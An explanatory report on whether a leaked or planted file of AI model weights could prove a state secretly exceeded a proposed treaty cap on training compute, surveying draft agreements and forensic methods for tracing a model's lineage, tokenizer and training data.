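# Planted AI model weights as evidence of a prohibited training run

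## What would a file of weights have to prove?

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Under such an agreement, one state might accuse another of secretly exceeding the cap and offer a copy of the resulting model as proof. The copy would be a file of *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds such a file can copy, alter and share it without leaving a trace, so someone who wanted a state accused could plant one. No such agreement is in force, and there is no public record of a planted file in a treaty dispute. The evidence on what weights can prove therefore comes from technical papers and from commercial disputes over who made a model.

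The *disputed file* is the set of weights presented as proof. The *accuser* is whoever presents it, and the *accused* is the state that supposedly trained the model. A *forger* is someone who made or altered the file to mislead. The forger may be the accuser, but the accuser could also be acting in good faith.

### Terms

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced AI models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights are useless without the *architecture*, which specifies how they combine, including the number, width and order of the model's layers. Using them also requires the *tokenizer*, which splits text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model works on. An *open-weight model* is one whose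 weights anyone can download.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers periodically save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. The first and usually largest stage is *pre-training*, and everything after it is *post-training*. *Fine-tuning* is post-training on a smaller dataset, typically to give a finished model some skill or manner. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies its behaviour without copying its weights. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

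A *hash* is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A *commitment* is a short cryptographic value of this kind that someone publishes in advance to fix a file's content without revealing it. Others can check a later copy against it. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some hypothesis were true. For two models, the hypothesis is usually independence, meaning that neither contributed to making the other, so a tiny p-value makes chance a poor explanation of their resemblance.

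### What the proposals would prohibit

The most useful text to argue from is a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what an agreement could look like.

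The draft's article on AI training sets its limits in FLOP. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can count operations. The rules come out like this:

| Training compute | New model, trained from scratch | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
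| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Prior report, approval and monitoring | Prior report, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Prior report, approval and monitoring | Prohibition |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition, barring a special exemption | Prohibition, barring a special exemption |

Before a run that needs approval, the state must hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The coalition's technical body can then ask for checkpoints, including the final model, and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It can also exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and an exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.

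That ceiling is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a hundred times the proposed limit. Some other proposals would allow larger runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which one would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27, while four name no figure. The same file could therefore prove a breach under one proposal but not under another.

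Most of these schemes try to verify compliance by monitoring AI chips, and a leaked model matters most where that monitoring fails. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, though a few years of serious work might change that. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a thousand would need about twelve days. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a facility of a thousand such chips can run on the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and they could not rule out well-hidden facilities ten or even a hundred times as large. A state that suspects a violation might therefore have little evidence except what an insider brings out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International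 Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes to work well, and the MIRI draft provides for reporting channels that can be anonymous.

Under the draft, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. "Credible information" is enough for a challenge inspection if the coalition's Executive Council agrees unanimously, and the accused must then open the site within 24 hours. "Credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence lets other states take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which can go as far as cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft's list of definitions does not include "credible".

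### Four claims

Suppose an anonymous source delivers a working mixture-of-experts model, including its weights, architecture and tokenizer. The model has 30 billion active parameters. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks of weights; the active parameters are those used for a given token.) The source says the model was trained on the accused's cluster in a run that exceeded the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

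The accusation holds only if a run of prohibited size took place, it happened after the rule took effect, the accused ran it, and it was not a declared or permitted run. Each of these claims needs its own proof, because even excellent evidence for one can fail to support the others.

A working model proves that somebody used compute to train it, and examiners can estimate how much from the number of active parameters and a guess at the amount of training text. But that total may be very different from the size of the run at issue. If the model in the example started as another developer's open-weight release, that developer may have used most of the 10^24 FLOP, and the accused may have added only a week of fine-tuning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also records disagreement over whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or include the compute used for post-training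 and for running the model. The MIRI draft gives post-training its own, lower ceiling, so examiners would need to identify the kind of run before they knew which limit applied.

The date matters because the draft does not outlaw models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them open-weight, and accept that nobody can stop people using those. Any training of such a model after the agreement takes effect counts as post-training, which is capped at 10^23 FLOP. The accuser therefore has to show that most of the training in the example happened after the agreement took effect. File dates are worthless for this, since anyone can edit them. Answers that show knowledge of recent events are better evidence, but they date only the training that supplied the knowledge, and somebody could have added that training to an old model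 with little compute and, below 10^22 FLOP, lawfully.

Whether the accused state ran the training seems the hardest of the four points to prove from a file. The draft makes this a little easier by holding each state responsible for every company and laboratory in its jurisdiction as well as its own ministries, but the accuser must still connect the run to that jurisdiction. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that once a model exists, its weights can be copied and moved without detection, so even a file found on a government server in the accused's capital would show only possession. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for the result.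 Shavit proposes that chips log snapshots of the weights they hold so that inspectors can match them to training records, but this evidence comes from outside the file, and an anonymous source may not be able to provide it.

The file can't show whether the training run was permitted. An exempt medical model and a clandestine one could have the same architecture and the same FLOP. Only the coalition's records would distinguish them, and the drafts differ on who may read those records. In the MIRI text, the technical body shares information on declared runs with the United States and China. *Article IV*, a close variant on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the supervising agency keep declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, so an accuser would have to ask the agency whether the model was on its list. The agency could at least check properly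 if it had asked for the final weights when the run ended, though holding them would make it another place from which a legal model could leak.

The list omits intent because the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes the four remaining claims more important, and all of them must be true. If examiners were 90 per cent sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, they would be about 66 per cent sure of the whole accusation. That may be plenty for an inspection, but it is weak support for an air strike.

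### Four things the file might be

The file in the example might be a genuine leak, as the source says. Such leaks do happen. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an anonymous user posted a model named "miqu-1-70b" in January 2024. People suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, partly because the posting gave Mistral's prompt format, and Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked it. He added that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, an open-weight model by Meta. An examiner who correctly identified the Llama ancestry could therefore have wrongly concluded that the file was a fake. Mistral's admission settled the matter, but an accused state has good reason not to make one.

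The file might be an *honest misattribution*, a real model that someone has mistakenly attributed to the wrong developer. In March 2026 a free and unusually capable model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports the widespread guess that it came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which people expected to release something similar. A week later the phone and car maker Xiaomi said the model was its own. The guess was reasonable, but a similar mistake in a treaty dispute could lead inspectors to suspect the wrong country.

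The file might also be an *altered copy of someone else's model*. A forger downloads an open-weight model, changes it enough to hide its origin, and attaches a false story about a secret cluster. The file did come from a large training run, but the original developer carried it out, perhaps legally and years earlier. The file is a forgery because of the story attached to it, since alteration alone does not show bad faith, as miqu illustrates.

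The last possibility is a *model trained in order to deceive*, for which the forger chooses data, a tokenizer and model behavior that point to the accused. A search for a hidden parent model would find nothing, because none exists. The forger has to pay for the compute, however, and actually using 10^24 FLOP to train the model would be the same breach the forger wants to blame on the accused. The obvious way to save money would be to train a smaller model that only appears to have used that much compute.

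### What examiners can do with the weights themselves

Hunter Alpha also shows how little a chat window reveals about a model. When Reuters reporters questioned it, its answers described it as Chinese and gave a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. When they asked who had developed it, the answer included only its name, parameter scale and context length. The reporters could reach the model only through a service that somebody else controlled, and the operator of such a service can add hidden instructions, filter the answers or replace the model overnight.

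Examiners who have the file on their own machines avoid the restrictions of a closed model. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models allow more research and testing than closed ones, and that anyone who holds a model can easily switch off the filters around it. Examiners can also compare the weights number by number with those of a *reference model*, meaning a model of known origin. They can read the tokenizer's whole vocabulary, obtain the exact probability that the model assigns to every possible next token, record its internal activity as it runs, and train it further to see how it responds. They can repeat any test as often as they like on an identical copy. Laboratories in different countries can use a hash taken on delivery to confirm that they all hold the same file, but not to establish what happened to it before then.

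Even with full access to the file, examiners may have no reference model from the accused to compare it with if the accused has never released one and does not cooperate. A forger would also have had the same access before the examiners did, and could have run every published test on the file before sending it in.

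## Is the file an altered copy of a known model?

Relabelling a public model is the easiest way to make a planted file, so it makes sense for examiners to look for a parent model first. A hash matches only exact copies, so they need a *lineage test*, which compares two models to determine whether one derives from the other or both derive from a common ancestor. The best of these tests now identify ordinary derived models almost without error, even after very long further training. Their accuracy on deliberately disguised files is less certain.

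### Why the starting numbers leave a mark

Before training, the developer's software fills the weight matrices with random numbers, a step called *initialization*. A short number called the *seed* determines which numbers it draws. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the model's prediction errors a little. Some of the initial randomness has no effect on those errors, so even a few trillion tokens of training can leave it in place.

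The order of the *hidden units* is the easiest example. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block, called the MLP, in which thousands of these units take the same input and each compute one number to pass on. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all the weights going in and out of them, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Nothing in training tends to move a unit to a different position. Unit 5 might start with a slightly stronger response to some pattern, training strengthens that response, and after fine-tuning the unit is still recognisable and still fifth. A second run on the same data from a different seed may well produce a unit with a similar function, but it would be fifth only by chance.

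*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) extends the argument to the internal coordinates in which a model represents its tokens. Rotating all of these coordinates together, and adjusting the other weights to compensate, changes none of the model's outputs. The rotation therefore doesn't change the training error, so training leaves the original orientation alone. This is exactly true only for some training algorithms, and the widely used AdamW is not one of them. Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches in models trained with AdamW on trillions of further tokens.

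### The permutation test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on the order of the hidden units. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random initializations. Two models with different seeds therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one was distilled from the other.

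To compare a disputed file with a reference model of the same architecture, examiners would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a measure of how close two sets of weights are (the *test statistic*). A simple one is the distance between them, which comes from the squared differences between corresponding weights.
2. Compute it for the reference model and the disputed file as they stand.
3. Shuffle the hidden units of the reference model at random. The shuffled copy behaves exactly like the original but stores its units in a different order. Compute the distance between this copy and the disputed file, and repeat for T different shuffles.
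4. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as close to the disputed file as the real reference model is. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (T + 1).

If the two models are independent, the reference model's real order has no special connection with the disputed file, because any other order was equally likely at initialization and ordinary training treats all orders alike. The real order should then be as likely to rank first as last. If it ranks above every shuffle, either this is a very unlikely coincidence or the models are related.

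Here is an invented example with four hidden units and only one weight per unit:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Squared distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.1 | |
| File A | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.04 |
| File B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 3.82 |

Four units have only 24 possible orders, so examiners can try them all. For File A, the other 23 orders all give a larger distance than the real one. The smallest of these distances is 0.52, from swapping units 2 and 3. The p-value is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04. For File B, 12 of the other 23 orders fit better than the real one, so the p-value is 13/24, or about 0.54, and examiners would have no reason to suspect a relationship.

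Real layers have thousands of units, too many to try every ordering, so Zhu and colleagues sampled 99 shuffles. That is quick, but the p-value can't fall below 1/100, which is weak evidence for a serious accusation. They therefore devised a faster version that pairs each hidden unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairing follows the original order, first with first and second with second. The distribution of this measure under random pairing is known, so examiners can calculate the p-value from a formula, without shuffling, and then combine the results from all the layers. For related models the p-value is typically smaller than 2.2 × 10^-308, which is about the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent at full precision.

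Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share the Llama-7B architecture and come from six separately trained base models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests found all 69. One related model was Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Even after that much further training, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. Meta trained its first Llama and Llama 2 separately but with the same architecture, and the two fast versions of the test gave that pair p-values of 0.60 and 0.25, so neither version identified them as related.

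Comparing the models' outputs would have worked much worse. By one standard measure, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Amber's did, even though CodeLlama was derived from Llama 2 and another group had trained Amber from scratch.

The permutation test's most useful property in a treaty dispute is that its proof assumes nothing about the second model. It requires only that the reference model had an ordinary initialization and ordinary training. If the reference is a well-documented public model, examiners can rely on a tiny p-value without trusting whoever supplied the disputed file. A large p-value is less reliable evidence that the models are unrelated, because a forger could fine-tune a public model and then shuffle its hidden units. The model would work just as well after the shuffle, but the test would probably not detect the relationship.

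### When the forger shuffles too

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, the *gate* and the *up projection*, and multiplies their results together. A forger who moves one set to a new position has to move the other with it, or the model breaks. The test therefore pairs up the units of the two models twice, once by the activity of their gates and once by the activity of their up projections. The two pairings match if the models are related, because both recover the same shuffle, whatever it was, but would match only by chance if the models are independent.

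The second test lacks the mathematical guarantee. It returns a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a p-value, but nobody has proved that it is one. Across the 141 independent pairs among the 21 Llama-type models, the numbers were spread almost evenly, as real p-values would be. For every related pair they were practically zero. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same code and dataset, changing only the seed and the order of the data, to see whether similar training could cause a false alarm. Over four checkpoints, the second test's lowest value was 0.027, and the other three were above 0.3. I would call that unremarkable for four readings, though examiners might want to see the experiment repeated on more than one pair.

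To imitate a determined forger, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replaced one of its MLP blocks with a new one trained from scratch to do the same job. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test detected the relationship every time. They did not test replacing all 32 blocks at once, which a more patient forger could do. There may also be disguises that nobody has thought of, and Zhu and colleagues say they can't list every change to the weights that leaves a model's outputs intact.

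The second test also works when the two architectures differ, and it can show where parts of a model came from. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by *pruning* Llama 3.1-8B (cutting out parts of it and training what was left). The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had supplied the smaller model's 28. Within a layer, it also matched the 8,192 hidden units Meta had kept to their originals among the larger model's 14,336. For older designs without gates, examiners first train a small gated replacement for the block and test that instead. This linked GPT-2 to a fine-tuned version of it.

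### The miqu file

The leak of miqu-1-70b is the closest thing to a real test of these methods on an anonymous file. VentureBeat reports that people noticed the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, which changes nearly every number in the file. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the file was a quantized copy of a model the company had retrained from Llama 2.

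Zhu and colleagues later ran the fast permutation test on Llama 2 70B and a converted copy of the file, and got a p-value below 2.2 × 10^-308. When they tested Llama 2 70B against two other models of the same shape, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, the p-values were 0.571 and 0.539. So traces of Llama 2's initialization seem to have survived both Mistral's retraining and the quantization.

The test confirmed the part of Mensch's account about Llama 2. It could not show whether Mistral had done the further training, because anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 and done the same.

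### Aligning the embeddings

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, needs less of the model. It starts with the *embedding matrix*, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and finds the rotation that brings one model's matrix as close as possible to the other's. If the disputed file derives from the reference model, the best rotation hardly changes the matrix. If a forger has also shuffled the coordinates, the best rotation will be close to that shuffle, which MDIR can recover. For unrelated models, the best rotation should be random.

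The score, c, measures how closely the best rotation resembles a pure shuffle. It can be no higher than n, the number of coordinates. Zhang and Goldstein bound the p-value by

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The exponential is roughly the chance that a random rotation would score c against one particular shuffle. The bound multiplies this chance by n! because the method picks the best of n! possible shuffles.

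In one of their experiments, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba with 896 coordinates, and replaced its tokenizer and embedding matrix, leaving the new matrix blank. They then trained the model on about 12 billion tokens. With n = 896, the score has to pass about 102 before the bound drops below 1. After 1.64 billion tokens the score was 94.5, so the match was not significant. It reached 179.6 after 3.28 billion tokens, with a p-value of about 10^-4750, and 325.9 by the end, with a p-value of about 10^-20806. The new embeddings had gradually aligned with the old coordinates because the rest of the network still used them. Changing the tokenizer might therefore hide a file's origin from this comparison for a while, but further training would make it detectable again.

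Exponents of this size depend on the assumption that the best rotation between unrelated models is completely random. If that is only roughly true, the real probability could be very different from 10^-20806, though it is hard to see how it could be large enough to matter. A small experiment by Zhang and Goldstein supports the assumption. They trained four models from two seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched, and models with different seeds did not, even when they had learned from the same data. By this definition, two models with the same seed count as related even if nobody copied any trained weights, so examiners should check whether a match arose only because two developers used the same code and default seed.

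Adding random noise to the weights is a poor way to hide a copy from MDIR. Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights to Qwen3-0.6B. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 50.4 to 27.1 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the alignment score was still 99.8 per cent of its maximum.

### How the methods compare

LeaFBench is a common benchmark for such tests. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which uses it to test another fingerprinting method, describes it as 149 model instances built on seven base models by means such as fine-tuning and merging. Zhang and Goldstein report these results for methods that need access to the weights:

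| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Orientation of weight matrices | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.6% | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Products of attention weight matrices | 99.2% | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same prompts | 89.2% | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Gradients of the two models | 81.2% | 0.798 | 37.4% |

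An AUC of 1 means that every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, while 0.5 is no better than guessing. MDIR scored a perfect 1, but Zhang and Goldstein note that none of the models in LeaFBench had its internal coordinates rearranged. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method recognises models whose makers were not hiding this kind of evidence. Zhu and colleagues found changes to the weights that stop HuRef from recognising a related model, and Zhang and Goldstein accept that some combinations of changes may do the same to MDIR.

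They also ran MDIR on 25 further models, including Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, whose origin is in dispute. Two others were Qwen mixture-of-experts models, the same type as the disputed file imagined earlier. Both were made by *upcycling*, which means copying the weights of a smaller, ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training it further. MDIR correctly linked them to the smaller models they came from. A forger who enlarged a public model this way would have a file of a new size and shape, but MDIR could still trace it to the original.

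REEF's similarity measure can give high scores to unrelated models, which explains its weaker results. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to random noise, with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, and got 0.976 out of 1. A standard correction reduced that to 0.001. But even with the correction, they got scores between 0.61 and 0.80 when they compared pairs of models from a set of seven, all from different releases and none derived from another. REEF treats models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5. Large models trained on similar text seem to develop similar internal activity. An accuser who relied on such a measure could find signs of shared origin in almost any two modern models, so examiners would do better to compare weights. Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the activity changes from one layer to the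 next, which distinguished between model families in their tests.

Most evaluations use fine-tuned versions of finished models, and the conference version of *SeedPrints* points out that this is the easy case. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the SeedPrints method to look for a mark that exists before training starts. An untrained model is already slightly biased toward some outputs, and the random seed determines which. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) explains how to look for this bias when only the two trained models are available, as would be the case in a dispute. Examiners feed random vectors into both models, record which dimensions of the final layer each is biased toward, and test whether the biases match. This could link a finished model to a checkpoint from very early in its training. However, according to Zhang and Goldstein, SeedPrints can't compare models with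 different tokenizers.

Several methods from the second half of 2026 try to make the comparison immune to shuffling. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply the weights going out of a block by the weights coming in. The order of the hidden units between them cancels out in the product, so a forger gains nothing by changing it. They then subtract the part of the product that looks much the same in all trained models and compare the rest. On small GPT-2-type models of about 30 million parameters, the resulting score separated all the descendants from all the independent and distilled models. On public models, it correctly separated three descendants of Llama 2 from seven lookalikes. The two models must have the same number of layers and the same width, so the method might not work on an upcycled or pruned file.

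*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can compare models of different depths. It reduces each model to eight numbers that describe how its gate weights vary from the first layers to the last. In a set of 29 pairs, the lowest similarity for a related or modified pair was 0.91 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.23. Despite this wide gap, it would be unwise to rest an accusation on the eight numbers alone, because they are a very compressed summary of a model.

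*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) looks for a looser link than descent, such as two models belonging to the same series. It compares the overall size of the weights in each layer. Over more than 110 pairs, its score separated unrelated models from models of the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, better than PDF did. This could help if the accused had never released the disputed model but had released a smaller one from the same series. The permutation test would find no link between those two models, because they share no weights. However, this similarity is only a hint about the maker, because another developer who followed the same recipe might produce a similar pattern.

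### Which model came first?

If a test links the disputed file to a public model, the file might be a relabelled copy of that model, which would defeat the accusation. But it might also be a secret base model from which somebody later made the public one, and that could support the accusation. Most lineage tests can't distinguish these cases because their score is the same whichever model came first.

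*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by using a third model from the same family, called a witness. The method treats each model as a point in space. Different fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in unrelated directions, so the lines from a parent to two of its children are nearly at right angles. The lines from one child to the parent and to the other child form a smaller angle, about 45 degrees if both children moved the same distance. Of the two models being compared, the parent is probably the one from which the lines to the other model and to the witness form the wider angle.

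Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families, relying on developers' statements about which model came from which. With one witness, it correctly identified the parent in 95.3 per cent of parent-child pairs, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4 per cent. A variant identified the original base model in all 16 families. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 per cent. Examiners would first need to know that the models were related, and would need a suitable witness. The signal can also weaken when a child has changed much less than the witness, which may well be true of a hastily relabelled file. Li and colleagues have not validated the method against deliberate tampering.

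A different approach might help if the accused refuses to hand over a reference model but allows examiners to query it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it keep some of this increase. If one model shows the increase for task A and another shows it for tasks A and B, the second is therefore more likely to be the child of the first than its parent. In tests on 25 small family trees using the actual training examples, the method identified the correct parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing in most of the trees. But the method assumes that examiners know all the fine-tuning tasks and have every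 model in the tree, and both assumptions would probably be false in a dispute over a secret model.

### What a match would settle

All these tests compare the file with models the examiners have, and examiners can't download the unreleased models of private companies or governments. If they find no match, the file could still be a copy of an unreleased model from a third country, or of a public model altered in a way the tests missed.

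Lineage tests also miss distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its much larger model, R1. He and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.98 between this model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That result correctly identifies where the weights came from, but not the source of much of the model's behaviour. A forger could similarly train a new model from scratch on the outputs of the accused's chatbot. The new model might sound very much like the accused's work, but a lineage test would correctly find no inherited weights.

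Anybody could download an open-weight model released by a company in the accused state and train it further, so a match between the file and such a model would not show who did the extra training. The p-value would be just as small if the accuser had done it. Treating the match as confirmation of the accusation would be the most dangerous misreading of the result. Linking the extra training to a particular state takes other evidence, such as the order of the training data, which some tests can check against a developer's records.

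A match is much more useful for exposing a false story. Suppose the file with 30 billion active parameters matches a public model released a year before the agreement took effect, and other evidence shows that the public model came first. The story of a secret run would then fail. The accuser could still allege a breach of the lower limit on further training, but would have to make that case separately, and the source would have lost much of its credibility.

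Such a search is also practical, because MDIR compares one pair of matrices at a time without running either model, so it can work on modest computers. Checking a thousand public models makes a chance match up to a thousand times more likely, but this hardly matters when the p-value has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. If the accused obtained a copy of the file, it could run the same search and publish the name of any parent model it found. Others could then check the match without the accused giving inspectors access to its data centres or its own unreleased models.

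## What do the tokenizer, the training data and the model's own answers reveal about its maker?

If the accused trained the disputed model from scratch and never released a relative of it, a lineage test will find nothing. Examiners must then rely on less direct traces, such as the tokenizer that came with the weights, signs of which text the model was trained on, and the model's answers about itself. People have used all of these to identify anonymous models, though not always correctly, and a third party could copy most of them.

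### How text shapes a tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers with an algorithm called *byte-pair encoding*. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The software splits a large sample of text into words and the words into bytes, which for English are single letters. It counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the sample, and counts again. An early round might join "t" and "h", and a later one "th" and "e". After tens of thousands of rounds, the developer has an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies in the same order to any new text.

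Each merge on the list was the most frequent pair at that moment, so the order reflects the text. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is rare in prose and very common in program code. Hayase and colleagues work backwards from such facts to the proportions of the text. Here is an invented example in which the text contains only English and code:

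| Pair | Occurrences per 1,000 characters of English | Occurrences per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" + "h" | 30 | 5 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 |
| space + space | 0 | 12 |

Call the English share α. If the first merge was the semicolon and line break, that pair was at least as common in the mixture as "t" + "h":

20(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 5(1 − α)

This gives α ≤ 1/3. If the second merge was "t" + "h", that pair was at least as common as the double space, so 30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 12(1 − α), and α is at least 7/37, or about 0.19. These two merges place the English share between 19 and 33 per cent, and a real list has tens of thousands of merges. Examiners would have only text similar to the original, so the inequalities never fit perfectly, and the method picks the proportions that violate them least.

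Hayase and colleagues tested how well they could estimate the mix of text used to train a tokenizer, using tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error works out at about 0.015 percentage points. It was more than one percentage point for a mixture of five kinds of mostly English text, such as books and web pages, which share much of their vocabulary. They also estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99 per cent English, GPT-3.5's on text that was 63 per cent code, and GPT-4o's on text that was 39 per cent non-English.

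An estimate like this could undermine a false story. If a source claims that the accused built the tokenizer for a model in its national language, but the tokenizer's training text contained almost none of that language, examiners should ask why. The estimate doesn't identify the maker, though, because developers reuse each other's tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 of its own. Several open models, including OLMo and Pythia, use the tokenizer of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX.

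A tokenizer can also be trained on different text from the model. Meta reported that about 82 per cent of the first Llama's training data came from two collections of web pages and 4.5 per cent from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 11 per cent web pages and 23 per cent books, and they suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different sample.

An exact match with a published tokenizer is poor evidence of who made a file, because anyone can copy the tokenizer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists tokenizers from Meta, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and DeepSeek that anyone can download, including their merge order. A match with a tokenizer that the accused had kept secret would be much better evidence, but examiners could confirm it only if the accused, or someone who had taken a copy, produced the original.

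### Rare tokens

The rarest entries in a vocabulary reveal more about particular sources. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) starts from a simple model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the text used to train the tokenizer. Common strings meet that threshold whatever the developer includes, but a rare string may meet it only because one dataset uses it constantly. Suppose the threshold is 5,000 occurrences, and a ministry's internal form number occurs 200 times in ordinary web text and 6,000 times in the ministry's archive. If the form number is a single token in the disputed file's vocabulary, the tokenizer was probably trained on the archive or something very like it.

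To judge how surprising such tokens are, Jain and colleagues build *shadow tokenizers* by the same procedure from known text. They measure how much of the candidate dataset falls on tokens that few of the shadows have, and compare the result with shadows built without that dataset. Their method needs between 8 and 20 shadows, while the best earlier one needs 96, and it is better overall at telling included datasets from excluded ones. A serious accusation would need a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent or lower. At 1 per cent, the new method does better with vocabularies of commercial size but loses some of the comparisons with small ones.

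Jain and colleagues also argue that examiners who already know which tokens exist learn almost nothing more about a single dataset from the merge order. This is compatible with the results of Hayase and colleagues, because the overall order depends on the broad composition of the text and rarely changes because of one dataset.

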